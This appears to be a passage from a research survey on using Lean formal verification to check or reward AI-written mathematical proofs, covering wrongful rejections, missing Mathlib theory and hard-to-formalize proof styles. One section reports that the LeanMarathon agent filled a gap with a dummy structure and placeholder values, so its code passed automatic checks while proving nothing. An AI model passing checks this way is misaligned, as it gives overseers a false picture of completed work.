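Many wrong labels remain in the corpus. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues believe that most of the 13 sound steps in each of the two audited mathematical classes failed in Lean for formal reasons and that the second model then misclassified them. These two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs left after the filter. About 22% of the remaining flagged steps are sound if the other mathematical classes contain no sound steps, and 43% are sound if those classes resemble the audited ones.

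Some of these cases depend on how much explanation a step needs. LeanPRM's benchmark includes the theorem that among any 1985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are possible, and each appears in a given number to an even or an odd power, so there are 512 patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. The fifth step of the proof is the claim that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs. The justification is by induction. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them match, so that pair can be set aside and the argument repeated with the rest.

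LeanPRM labels the fifth step an unjustified assumption. But each round uses two numbers and yields one pair, which gives the claimed count, so many graders would accept the step. The sixth step is weaker because it indexes the pairs by the square roots of their products, which undercounts them if two pairs have the same product. The first step that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each flagged was the sixth. A small verifier trained partly on LeanPRM flagged the fifth, matching the label.

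When the filter removes a wrongly rejected proof from the incorrect examples, it doesn't add that proof to the correct ones. Every correct example in the corpus is therefore a proof that the model managed to code in Lean.

Even so, the labels were useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels to judge the steps of prose proofs, and compared it with the same model trained equally long on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The LeanPRM version labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of the proofs in LeanPRM's own benchmark, compared with 60.3% for the PRM800K version. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. When picking one proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the LeanPRM version chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K version and 32.4% for random choice.

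The exception was ProcessBench, a benchmark of shorter solutions, where the PRM800K version led by 8.1 points. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification. In a separate, longer training run, the number of flags placed before ProcessBench's first error rose from 158 to 379. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the difference in conventions explains most of the gap, but they did not test this. Training on wrongly rejected steps would also teach a verifier to flag too early, and the published results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

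### Correct student proofs in LeanSide

LeanSide offers evidence from human judges. Guo and colleagues used it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course, where students typed their proofs or uploaded handwritten ones. The system breaks a proof into minimal claims and turns each one into a separate Lean lemma. A prover then tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to retry when it fails. If it proves them all, a final component checks whether the lemmas together establish the theorem.

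Two researchers who knew the course reviewed the 137 proofs from the study sessions and consulted the instructor when they disagreed. They judged 56 proofs fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false-negative rate of 27% (15/56). The proofs were not all independent because students could resubmit an unchanged proof after a rejection, so the same mistake by the system could count more than once.

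The loss was much smaller for single claims. The reviewers found 1,038 claims that were correct by the course rubric. LeanSide changed the meaning of 18 in translation and rejected 40 of the other 1,020, or about 4%. Under that rubric, a valid claim could still count as wrong if its level of detail didn't match, so the rejection rate among all mathematically valid claims could differ from 4%.

Guo and colleagues give two main causes. The first is the prover. To respond quickly, LeanSide uses fast models with weaker reasoning and supports them with a library of short lemmas built around the expected solutions. The researchers had tested this library on full-credit proofs from earlier exams and added lemmas where the prover failed. That gave LeanSide an advantage over a general-purpose pipeline, but only for familiar approaches. If a student used an uncommon strategy, or stated a true fact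 that no expected solution uses, the library might lack the lemma the prover needed.

The second cause is information that mathematicians leave unstated. A student might write P = UΣV in a problem about singular value decomposition, where any reader would understand that the letters stand for matrices of suitable sizes. LeanSide could translate them as real numbers, and the claim would then fail.

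Students were good at recognizing these mistakes, and their verdicts matched the experts' on 99% of inaccurate feedback. When they thought the system was wrong, they resubmitted the same proof, added detail to help the prover, or stopped once they were sure the disputed step was right. A policy in training can't disregard a mistaken reward as the students did, because training adjusts it according to the reward even when the reward is wrong.

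Neither LeanPRM nor LeanSide checked proofs from a policy it was training, so both audits describe proofs that nobody had optimized to pass. Training a policy on the verdicts would change its proofs and therefore the rejection rate.

### How rejected steps add up

A 4% failure rate on correct claims compounds over a long proof. If each correct claim passes independently at LeanSide's measured rate of 980/1,020, a correct proof with n claims passes with probability (980/1,020)^n.

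| Claims in the proof | Chance of at least one wrongful rejection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 40 | 80% |

Independence is a strong assumption, and LeanSide's own results don't quite fit it. Its proofs averaged about 8.5 claims, and at that length the formula predicts that 29% of correct proofs would have at least one claim rejected. LeanSide marked an error in 20% of correct proofs. Fully correct proofs may have been shorter than average. Rejections may also cluster in proofs that take an unusual approach, leaving ordinary proofs with none.

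An earlier system from the same group gives clearer evidence of uneven losses. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to translate 150 correct proofs in elementary arithmetic, averaging six steps each. The translation matched a reference version for 56.8% of the steps. If each step's success were independent of the others, only 3% of six-step proofs would match in full, but 18.0% of the proofs did. Shorter proofs, which have fewer steps to get right, explain some of the difference, and the rest suggests that good translations tend to occur in the same proofs. These are not rejection rates, since a translation can differ from the reference and still be valid, and GPT-4o mini is an old model. But they suggest that multiplying step-level success rates can overstate how many proofs a checker rejects. If the losses cluster by approach, they also affect some kinds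 of argument much more than the average suggests.

### Checkers that can leave a step undecided

LeanTutor stops at the first Lean error, other than one for an unfinished proof, and treats it as the student's mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the error may instead come from the translation into Lean. Other systems record the cause of a failure before judging the proof.

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give each step of a solution one of four states: it needs no checking, the formalizer could not translate it, the prover proved its translation, or the prover failed to prove its translation. They recognize that the prover can fail on a correct step, so no single state decides the outcome. A very small neural network estimates how likely the solution is to be correct from the whole sequence of states.

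The states carry useful information. Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% of 500 competition problems correctly with one attempt each. Using the states alone to choose among five attempts raised this to 55.1%. Adding the states to an existing verifier for prose raised that verifier's result from 58.1% to 60.0%. But Liu and colleagues trained the network on solutions whose final answers they could check. A proof has no final answer, so the same method would need proofs already known to be right or wrong. They also did not use Safe as a training reward, and cite the amount of computation it needs as an obstacle. It makes up to three attempts to translate each step and up to 16 to prove it.

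*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) requires positive evidence of an error before Lean can count against a step. The system picks out suspicious steps, translates each into a Lean statement, and has a language model check that the statement is faithful. It then tries to prove the statement or, if the step looks wrong, its negation. The result is "passed" if it proves the statement and "refuted" if it proves the negation or finds a counterexample. If it runs out of time or never obtains a faithful statement, the result is "inconclusive". In the acquaintance proof, for example, the prover might fail to show that a person who knows everybody must know the person with degree 0. FaithSieve would mark that step inconclusive and would not reject the proof for that failure alone.

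A language model combines this evidence into a final verdict. Wang and colleagues used labels from mathematics PhD students to compare these verdicts with GPT-5.4's direct judgments of the same proofs.

| | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct olympiad proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Flawed olympiad proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| Correct university proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
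| Flawed university proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve wrongly rejected fewer than half as many correct proofs as a language model did, and accepted almost no additional flawed ones. The comparison didn't include a checker that rejects whatever Lean cannot prove, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the "inconclusive" verdict.

In further tests on the olympiad proofs, the full system classified 93.7% correctly, compared with 88.0% without any formal or arithmetic checks and 86.3% with those checks but a looser faithfulness test. The last two figures differ by only six proofs, but the formal evidence didn't help unless the system screened translations strictly. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found that the strict test had rejected 10 of 115 faithful ones and accepted 13 of 20 unfaithful ones. If FaithSieve refutes an unfaithful statement, it can still mark a correct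 step wrong on the basis of a valid Lean proof.

Training with such a checker also requires deciding what reward to give an inconclusive proof. Zero reward penalizes the policy just as a rejection would, while full reward would reinforce arguments that Lean cannot check. Leaving these proofs out of training, as Leang and colleagues do with answers whose code never runs, avoids both problems, but the policy then learns nothing from correct proofs that the formalizer can't handle.

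## What Mathlib lacks, especially in geometry and combinatorics

Even a formalizer that writes excellent Lean can fail on a correct proof because Mathlib lacks the mathematics that the proof uses. If a definition is missing, nobody can write the claim in Lean. If a theorem that the proof cites is missing, the formalizer can write the claim but must first prove the theorem and everything it rests on. If a small routine fact that the informal proof assumes is missing, the formalizer must prove it before completing the step that uses it. Mathlib grows constantly, so any account of its gaps holds only for a particular date.

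### Claims that nobody can state yet

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of missing definitions. The team read all 207 papers that this leading journal published from 2020 to mid-2026 and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean, from 1 (Mathlib already has every definition) to 5 (the definitions alone would be a major research project). They then stated 50 of the theorems by hand and posted them on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for Lean proofs.

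| Rating | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |

Mathlib had every necessary definition for only 40 of the papers (19%), while 74 (36%) got a rating of 4 or 5. The 50 statements took ten months, and the team also added missing definitions to Mathlib in that time. Browning and colleagues list several areas whose theorems were often "essentially impossible to even state" in October 2026, including Riemannian and symplectic geometry, Lie theory and moduli stacks.

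The team stated theorems from 8 of the 13 combinatorics papers and 6 of the 10 in convex and discrete geometry, but only 3 of the 27 in differential geometry and none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. These shares are only a rough measure of Mathlib's coverage, because the team started with the easiest statements and also tried to represent many fields. Still, they suggest that Mathlib's worst gaps in geometry concern curved spaces rather than points and lines in the plane, and that research combinatorics is comparatively easy to state.

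Training problems are usually more elementary than *Annals* papers, so Mathlib lacks less of what they need. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields and stated 298 of them in Lean. They put off the other 23 (7%) because of gaps in Mathlib as of August 2026. Some of their candidate problems in Riemannian geometry, for example, needed specialized definitions and results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which limits how fast the volume of a ball can grow in certain curved spaces.

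The gap is smaller again in a standard graduate textbook. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, asked six AI systems to state all 1,966 exercises of Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra* in Lean. For 60 exercises (3%), none of the six produced code that Lean accepted. Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to missing definitions, because 39 of the 60 exercises come from the advanced Chapters 10–18 and models tend to invent names when Mathlib lacks what they need. The pattern makes this explanation reasonable but doesn't establish the cause of each failure.

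A formalizer could write the missing definition, but the pipeline would then depend on that definition being correct. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes early experiments in which one wrong definition deep in the code undermined every theorem the system was supposed to prove. Experts make such mistakes too. After Browning and colleagues had reviewed their 50 statements by hand, AI audits found errors in 11 of the formalizations.

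### Proofs that rest on missing theory

A theorem can be easy to state in Lean but infeasible to prove there. Browning and colleagues' dataset includes elementary statements about finite groups whose proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of that classification runs to more than ten thousand pages, and nobody had formalized it by October 2026.

The unit-distance problem shows what can happen when a system tries anyway. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that, for some constant C and all large n, the number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n). OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. The claim involves only points, distances and counting, but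 its proof uses deep algebraic number theory. Morrison set the claim as a problem on LeanEval in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to formalize this proof. In their system, one agent turns a paper into a Lean file of unproved lemmas, and other agents prove them from the bottom up. Agents may leave a `sorry` temporarily, but they may not add axioms. Mathlib had almost none of the required number theory, so the system had no legitimate starting point. It modeled a number field as a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled and passed all the automatic checks, but it proved nothing of interest. The run then stalled because the later geometric steps needed actual number fields.

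A pipeline that rewarded each step separately would have counted the fake step as proved. Missing theory can therefore cause false positives as well as false negatives, at least when the checker doesn't require that the steps together prove the original theorem.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues concluded that their system could organize a proof but could not supply a field of mathematics that the library lacked. Other systems soon got much further. In June 2026, the same month *LeanMarathon* appeared, *Beyond the Library* (2026) presented a formalization of the same disproof in 14,831 lines of Lean. It assumes two theorems from earlier literature, one of them by Golod and Shafarevich. Another system, Aleph Prover, needed about 33,000 lines and made the same two assumptions, so a strict reward would give neither version any credit.

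More complete versions also exist. The GitHub user plby published a Lean proof of OpenAI's result in *Erdos90*, including a version for LeanEval, which does not allow extra axioms. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes a different, one-page disproof by L. Alpöge, without `sorry` or extra axioms. Alpöge's result is weaker than OpenAI's but still refutes the 1946 conjecture.

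LeanMarathon did build missing theory when the gap was a chain of lemmas rather than a whole field. One of its successful runs was on a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The proof needed the fact that the Dirichlet eta function is increasing. Mathlib lacked both this fact and the comparison of probability distributions behind it, which the paper covers in one sentence. The agents added deeper and deeper lemmas until they reached statements they could prove, and closed the original gap seven rounds later. The whole run cost the equivalent of $189 in model fees.

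### Routine steps that stall

Some of the most frustrating gaps are facts that no mathematician would bother to cite. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls these folklore lemmas. It mentions Terence Tao's 2023 project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, in which the interesting mathematics went comparatively smoothly and the "obvious" technical steps took longest. Basic properties of independent random variables were especially troublesome.

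Such steps can expand greatly in Lean, as they did in the hardest target LeanMarathon completed. The paper's proof took about 62 lines of prose, and the Lean version needed roughly 84 separate entries. One "routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and a remark that an induction gives the result became a 22-part construction of a probability space. The number theory, which the paper gave in full, expanded much less.

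A human grader would readily accept these remarks, but a formalizer has to derive each one, which uses up its context and adds chances for error. A correct proof that relies on several of them can therefore fail even though none is difficult.

Liu, Xie and colleagues looked for missing lemmas in advance by having a language model read Mathlib files and suggest useful facts that seemed to be absent. Other steps in their pipeline removed suggestions that looked false and repaired the Lean code, leaving 4,028 statements. Seven model configurations, including two of GPT-5.1, together proved 37% of them, and none proved more than about 19% alone.

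In an audit of a sample of the unproved statements, 78% were mathematically sound. If that share holds for all unproved statements, about 86% of the benchmark is true, and the models together proved about 43% of the true statements. The best single model proved about 22%.

Those rates are low for supposedly routine facts, but the models date from 2025 and could not search Mathlib. The statements are also a model's guesses about what the library lacks, not lemmas that someone needed during a proof. The benchmark therefore shows that such lemmas can be hard to prove on demand, but not how often they block a correct proof.

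### Combinatorics and objects made for one problem

Competition combinatorics is not easy to state in Lean, though research combinatorics may be. *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) presents 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, 36 of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It compares the length of its statements with those in three other benchmarks, leaving out imports and comments.

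| Benchmark | Combinatorics problems | Length of Lean statements |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | none | all within 15 lines |
| FIMO | none | all within 15 lines |
| PutnamBench | fewer than 30 | some of 16–30 lines |
| CombiBench | 100 | some of 16–30 lines, and almost all of those above 30 |

Neither miniF2F nor FIMO, whose olympiad problems are in algebra and number theory, tests combinatorics. In a separate count of all nonblank lines, more than a quarter of the CombiBench files had over 20, and the longest had 67.

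The six people who formalized the problems had each spent over a year learning Lean, and one was a major contributor to Mathlib, but almost every IMO problem still took them more than three hours. Some took more than eight. Liu, Lin and colleagues say this was because Mathlib had few theorems about combinatorics and many problems needed definitions that no other problem would use.

Problem 3 of the 2004 IMO illustrates the second difficulty. It asks which rectangles can be covered, without gaps or overlaps, by copies of a "hook" made of six unit squares. CombiBench leaves the problem out because the hook appears in a picture. To state it in Lean, someone would have to encode the hook as six pairs of coordinates, describe its rotations and reflections, and define what it means for the placed copies to cover every cell exactly once. An algebraic inequality needs none of this, because Mathlib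 already has real numbers, powers and sums.

The proof also takes extra work. Mathlib has thousands of lemmas about real numbers but none about hooks, so the formalizer would have to prove even that a rotated hook still has six cells. However large Mathlib becomes, it will lack lemmas about objects invented for a single problem.

Research combinatorics more often concerns general objects, such as graphs, that Mathlib already has. The Ramsey number of s and k, for instance, is the smallest n such that any group of n people contains s mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. Pegden needed only two short definitions for it, which amount to this:

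```lean
def Forces (s k n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ G : SimpleGraph (Fin n),
    (∃ A, G.IsNClique s A) ∨ (∃ B, Gᶜ.IsNClique k B)

noncomputable def ramsey (s k : ℕ) : ℕ := sInf {n | Forces s k n}
```

A clique is a set of people who all know one another, `Gᶜ` swaps acquaintances and strangers, and `sInf` gives the smallest n. The difference between general and invented objects probably explains why combinatorics did so well in the *Annals* survey and so badly in CombiBench.

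The best model in the original CombiBench test, Kimina-Prover, solved 7 of the 100 problems. We can infer little about today's provers from that May 2025 result, but encoding the problems still takes effort.

### Figures, constructions and geometry engines

Plane geometry is hard to formalize partly because its proofs often rely on a picture. For example, a proof may say that angle ABC is the sum of angles ABD and DBC. This requires D to lie inside angle ABC, which a reader sees in the figure. A formalizer has to prove it from the problem's definition of D, and that can take longer than the rest of the argument.

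Constructions are even harder to formalize. Six exercises in Dummit and Foote lead up to the regular 17-gon. Lee and colleagues note that the first two are pure algebra, but the rest involve plane geometry and the construction itself, with figures of the intermediate steps. Because a straightedge-and-compass construction is a procedure, the formalizer has to specify in Lean which points are given, which lines and circles one may draw, and how each new point arises as an intersection. When a line crosses a circle twice, the formalizer must also specify which crossing the proof uses. Lee and colleagues point to a partial formalization of constructible numbers, which works with field extensions, but they expect that a proper treatment of the constructions would take considerable effort.

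People who formalize geometry sometimes assume the results that Mathlib lacks. *Circles determined by planar point sets* (August 2026) came with a Lean file that checks the algebra and counting in its proof but takes the theorems about Euclidean and projective geometry as hypotheses. This is disclosed in the file and is a sensible compromise for a research paper. A reward pipeline would have to reject the file, because adding hypotheses changes the theorem.

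Google DeepMind avoided the problem at the 2024 IMO by using two systems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof, which writes Lean, solved three non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest. A dedicated system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they reached the level of a silver medal. (Liu, Lin and colleagues credit AlphaProof with four problems, apparently counting the geometry problem as well.)

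A dedicated geometry engine works in a small language of points, lines, circles and their relations. It can apply the standard rules of olympiad geometry directly, without first deriving them from Mathlib's general definitions of space and angle. This leaves the creative steps, such as suggesting an extra point to draw, to a language model. But such an engine can only be used for training on problems its language can express.

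The two problems that DeepMind's systems left unsolved in 2024 were both combinatorial. Two problems are too few to show a general weakness. Missing definitions also cannot fully explain the failures, since Mathlib had complete proofs of both problems by May 2025.

Lean has since partly caught up. Harmonic, the company behind *Aristotle* (2025), published Lean proofs of Problems 1–5 of the 2025 IMO, including Problem 2, which was plane geometry. In combinatorial geometry, *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) had a full Lean proof of its main theorem in October 2026. The theorem shows that the share of n points one can always select with no two at distance 1 approaches the greatest density of a region of the plane with the same property. The Lean proof needed no extra axioms and reused 70 files from an earlier OpenAI formalization.

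### Building the missing mathematics

Pegden argues that translating proofs into Lean ought to be routine. Mathematicians call a proof rigorous when they could expand any step to any level of detail, so a model that understands the proof should be able to keep expanding it until each piece is easy to formalize. In his system, Trellis, an agent that can't prove a lemma in Lean must break it into smaller lemmas with prose proofs, and other agents check that the new lemmas add detail.

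In May 2026 Trellis formalized a new paper by Domagoj Bradač that improved a 50-year-old lower bound on Ramsey numbers. The formalization took about two days and 35% of the weekly allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription, and was finished three days after the paper appeared online. The result was 12,854 lines of Lean with no `sorry` or extra axioms. The prose grew from about 3,700 words in the paper to over 15,000. Formalizing a second Ramsey paper took two weeks while Trellis was still under development, and a person had to direct the final repairs.

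These results are impressive for a field that CombiBench had presented as especially weak a year earlier. But two successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and Pegden's argument works best when a paper contains most of its own reasoning. If a proof cites a theorem whose own proof runs to thousands of pages, expanding every step may be possible in principle but hopeless as a way to compute a reward.

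*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks and other sources, chosen because Mathlib did not cover them directly. Experts wrote the statements and the definitions they required. Nine models tried to prove the theorems, with access to Mathlib, Lean's error messages and up to $200 of computation per task. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 281 (82%), and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211 (62%).

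| Subject | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Graph theory and additive combinatorics | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Algebraic geometry | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Lie groups and algebras | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 |

Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions and extra lemmas in 93%. The median solution had 300 lines of code that the proof used, and almost all of the code went into supporting material rather than the final argument. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that particular models specialized in particular fields. The amount of supporting theory a model could build mattered more. The sample has few combinatorics tasks and no source on classical plane geometry, so it is not enough to compare those two subjects with the rest.

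On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with tools and repeated attempts, but only 6 with one attempt and no tools. This supports the suspicion that the lack of feedback contributed heavily to the near-zero Lean scores in FATE and MA-ProofBench.

The cost is a serious obstacle for a reward pipeline. The nine models' runs cost about $125,600 in total, or roughly $41 per run. At that rate, checking eight sampled answers to each of 1,000 problems in GRPO training would cost around $330,000 per pass. Sharing the supporting theory among answers to the same problem could reduce this considerably.

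It is also unclear how closely such a system would follow the proof it received. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks when Arnal and colleagues gave it the textbook's informal proof and 200 when they did not. Some runs without the textbook found shorter arguments that suited Lean better, but these don't help in judging the policy's own argument.

### A growing library

The natural remedy is to keep what these systems build. LeanMarathon reused all 59 entries from its first number theory run when it moved on to two harder theorems from the same paper. Liu, Xie and colleagues produced 1,506 proved lemmas, and Mathlib has accepted a small selection of them. By September 2026, *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive that AI systems maintain, listed more than 100 formalization projects, including one on complex analysis and one on Euclidean distance geometry.

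This kind of growth still depends on careful review. Lean rejects bad proofs, but a bad definition can spoil every theorem that uses it. Browning and colleagues considered using definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-managed library, but warn that each one would need checking. They also report 511 corrections to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 Lean statements as of October 2026. Arnal and colleagues add that code can pass Lean's kernel without being general or maintainable enough for Mathlib.

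Library changes also cause new failures. The projects in Lean Pool come from Lean versions between 4.6 and 4.34, so combining them takes work. In the textbook test, Lee and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came from lemmas and definitions that Mathlib had renamed or restructured since the model was trained. A formalizer with fixed weights can therefore get worse at using Mathlib as the library improves, unless it can search the current version.

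### Topics that never enter the training set

Missing definitions have a less visible effect. A pipeline needs a Lean statement before it can check a proof, so a problem that nobody can state in Lean usually drops out before training begins. Because the checker never rejects a proof of that problem, the loss doesn't appear in any false-negative rate.

Benchmark builders already select problems this way. Browning and colleagues note that the pipeline behind ArXivLean, a benchmark of recent research results, is instructed to skip any theorem whose definitions are not in Mathlib. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that AutoformBench covers only what one can currently express on top of Mathlib. Yuan and colleagues more helpfully kept their 23 unstated problems for other tests and reported the number. These are all benchmarks, but an automatic pipeline for training problems faces the same obstacle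 because it has to discard statements that don't compile.

The effect on the overall loss is easy to calculate. If a share u of correct proofs concerns topics that Lean cannot state, and the checker rejects a share r of the rest, then the share that can earn no reward is

u + (1 − u) × r.

If r = 0.28, the rate in the LeanPRM sample, the total is 33% when u = 0.07 (the share of problems that MathAdv postponed) and 54% when u = 0.36 (the share of *Annals* papers rated 4 or 5). These totals are only illustrations, since nobody has measured r on those collections.

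The true r for newly covered topics could well be higher, because the LeanPRM and LeanSide rates both come from parts of mathematics that suit Lean unusually well.

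## Proof styles that resist formalization

A correct proof can fail because of the kind of argument it uses, even when Mathlib contains everything the theorem needs. Most theorems have more than one proof, and some proofs are much harder to write in Lean than others. A well-known domino puzzle shows how large the difference can be.

### A colouring proof and a computation

Remove two opposite corners from a chessboard. Dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot tile the other 62 squares. The usual proof takes two lines:

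> Every domino covers one black and one white square, so a tiling would cover the same number of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other.

To state the theorem in Lean, a formalizer has to turn the board into a finite set of coordinates, define a domino as a pair of adjacent squares, and define a tiling as a partition of the board into dominoes:

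```lean
def board : Finset (ℕ × ℕ) :=
  (Finset.range 8 ×ˢ Finset.range 8) \ {(0, 0), (7, 7)}

def IsDomino (d : Finset (ℕ × ℕ)) : Prop :=
  ∃ i j, d = {(i, j), (i + 1, j)} ∨ d = {(i, j), (i, j + 1)}

theorem no_tiling : ¬ ∃ T : Finset (Finset (ℕ × ℕ)),
    (∀ d ∈ T, IsDomino d) ∧
    (T : Set (Finset (ℕ × ℕ))).PairwiseDisjoint id ∧
    T.biUnion id = board
```

The last two conditions require that the dominoes in `T` don't overlap and that together they cover exactly the board.

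The statement contains no colours, so the formalizer has to add them. One way is to define `colour` as 1 on squares where i + j is even and −1 on the others. The proof then needs three facts:

```lean
have each  : ∀ d ∈ T, ∑ s ∈ d, colour s = 0
have split : ∑ s ∈ board, colour s = ∑ d ∈ T, ∑ s ∈ d, colour s
have total : ∑ s ∈ board, colour s = -2
```

The first two facts together make the board's total 0, which contradicts the third.

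The fact `each` corresponds to the first half of the prose. To prove it, the formalizer must treat horizontal and vertical dominoes separately, show that a domino's two squares are different, and show that moving one square changes the parity of i + j. The fact `split` has no counterpart in the prose, because any reader can see that counting colours square by square gives the same result as counting them domino by domino. In Lean this is a theorem about sums over disjoint unions, and using it requires a proof that the dominoes don't overlap. The fact `total` is a finite calculation. A good formalizer should manage all three, but could get a lemma name or a type wrong in any of them.

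Now take a 2×4 board and remove two opposite corners. Six squares remain, and a domino fits in six places. Give each place the number 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. Exactly one domino covers each square, so the numbers for the places that include a given square add up to 1. This gives six equations, and `omega` can prove without help that they have no solution:

```lean
example (a b c d e f : ℕ)
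    (h1 : a + e = 1) (h2 : a + b + f = 1) (h3 : b = 1)
    (h4 : c = 1) (h5 : c + d + e = 1) (h6 : d + f = 1) : False := by
  omega
```

The formalizer would still have to connect the equations to tilings, unless the pipeline's theorem already has this form, but proving the contradiction itself takes one word. The colouring is implicit in the arithmetic. `h2` and `h5` are the equations for the two remaining squares of one colour, and the other four are for the squares of the other colour. In each group the left sides add up to a + b + c + d + e + f, but the right sides add up to 2 in the first group and 4 in the second.

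Computation works on one board at a time. The full-size board has 108 places for a domino and so 2^108 sets of placements, too many to check one by one, though linear arithmetic might still work. The colouring argument covers every board with even sides and explains more, but it takes more work to formalize because `total` is no longer a finite calculation in the general form and needs its own proof.

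### What mathematicians leave unsaid

The phrases "by symmetry" and "without loss of generality" let a writer prove one case instead of several. If a claim about real numbers a and b stays the same when they are swapped, the writer can assume a ≤ b. Lean's `wlog` tactic allows this assumption but creates a second goal, which is to derive the general claim from the special case. For two numbers, that is usually easy. In the chessboard problem, a writer might add that by symmetry it doesn't matter which pair of opposite corners is missing. The formalizer would have to define a reflection of the board and prove that it turns tilings into tilings.

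Arguments that rely on a graph can take even more work to formalize. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes DSP+, a system in which one model drafts a proof, a second turns the draft into Lean subgoals, and a third helps a search program prove them. The paper gives an example of a proof it considers hard to formalize, the standard solution to Problem 9 of the 2020 AMC 12A, an American high-school contest. The problem asks how many solutions tan 2x = cos(x/2) has from 0 to 2π, and the solution is to draw both graphs and count the five crossings.

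A Lean proof has to replace the drawing with an argument. The graph of tan 2x breaks at four points, which leaves five branches. On each branch, tan 2x rises while cos(x/2) falls, so they meet at most once, and the intermediate value theorem shows that they do meet. Mathlib also defines the tangent as 0 at the break points, so the formalizer must check that cos(x/2) is not 0 at any of them, since a zero there would create an extra solution. The graphical proof doesn't need this check.

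Counting proofs often describe a correspondence in words. For example, a nonempty finite set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, because adding a fixed element to each subset that lacks it, and removing it from each subset that has it, pairs the even subsets with the odd ones. In Lean, a formalizer would typically define a map in each direction, then prove that each map takes values in the right collection and that the two maps are inverses. The same result follows from expanding (1 − 1)^n with the binomial theorem, and Mathlib already has the resulting identity.

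Mathematicians rarely declare types, which makes their proofs harder to formalize. LeanSide, for example, could translate the students' matrices as real numbers. Cao and colleagues describe an expression in which Lean treats 2 as a natural number and then reports an error because it can't raise a natural number to a real power. Problems with subtraction are harder to notice because Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 for natural numbers without reporting an error.

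Experts also share conventions about when an expression makes sense. A mathematician who writes log x assumes that x is positive. Mathlib instead defines log, square root and division for all real inputs, so that log 0, √(−1) and 1/0 are all 0. The formalizer therefore has to notice the unwritten assumption and add it.

Finally, some steps that readers accept immediately are too large for automated tactics. Cao and colleagues give the example that if a and b are integers and a + √b = 7 + √11, then a = 7 and b = 11. The proof depends on √11 being irrational. Another of their examples, π > 3.1415, is hard only for a system that fails to find the bound in Mathlib.

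How large a step a proof can take depends on the prover. With 128 attempts per problem, DSP+ solved 74.2% of miniF2F's test problems when a trained model suggested tactics, but 47.5% when the search used only a fixed list of common tactics such as `omega` and `nlinarith`. The same models wrote the drafts and subgoals in both cases, so many of the additional failures probably came from a step that the fixed list couldn't prove.

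### The same argument in different words

Gui and colleagues tested how much the wording of a proof affects its translation. Two language models each rewrote 744 theorems and their proofs in two ways, freely and as numbered steps, giving five versions of each with the original. Seven formalizers translated every version once. A translation counted as fully correct if it passed the checks on compilation, statement and proof.

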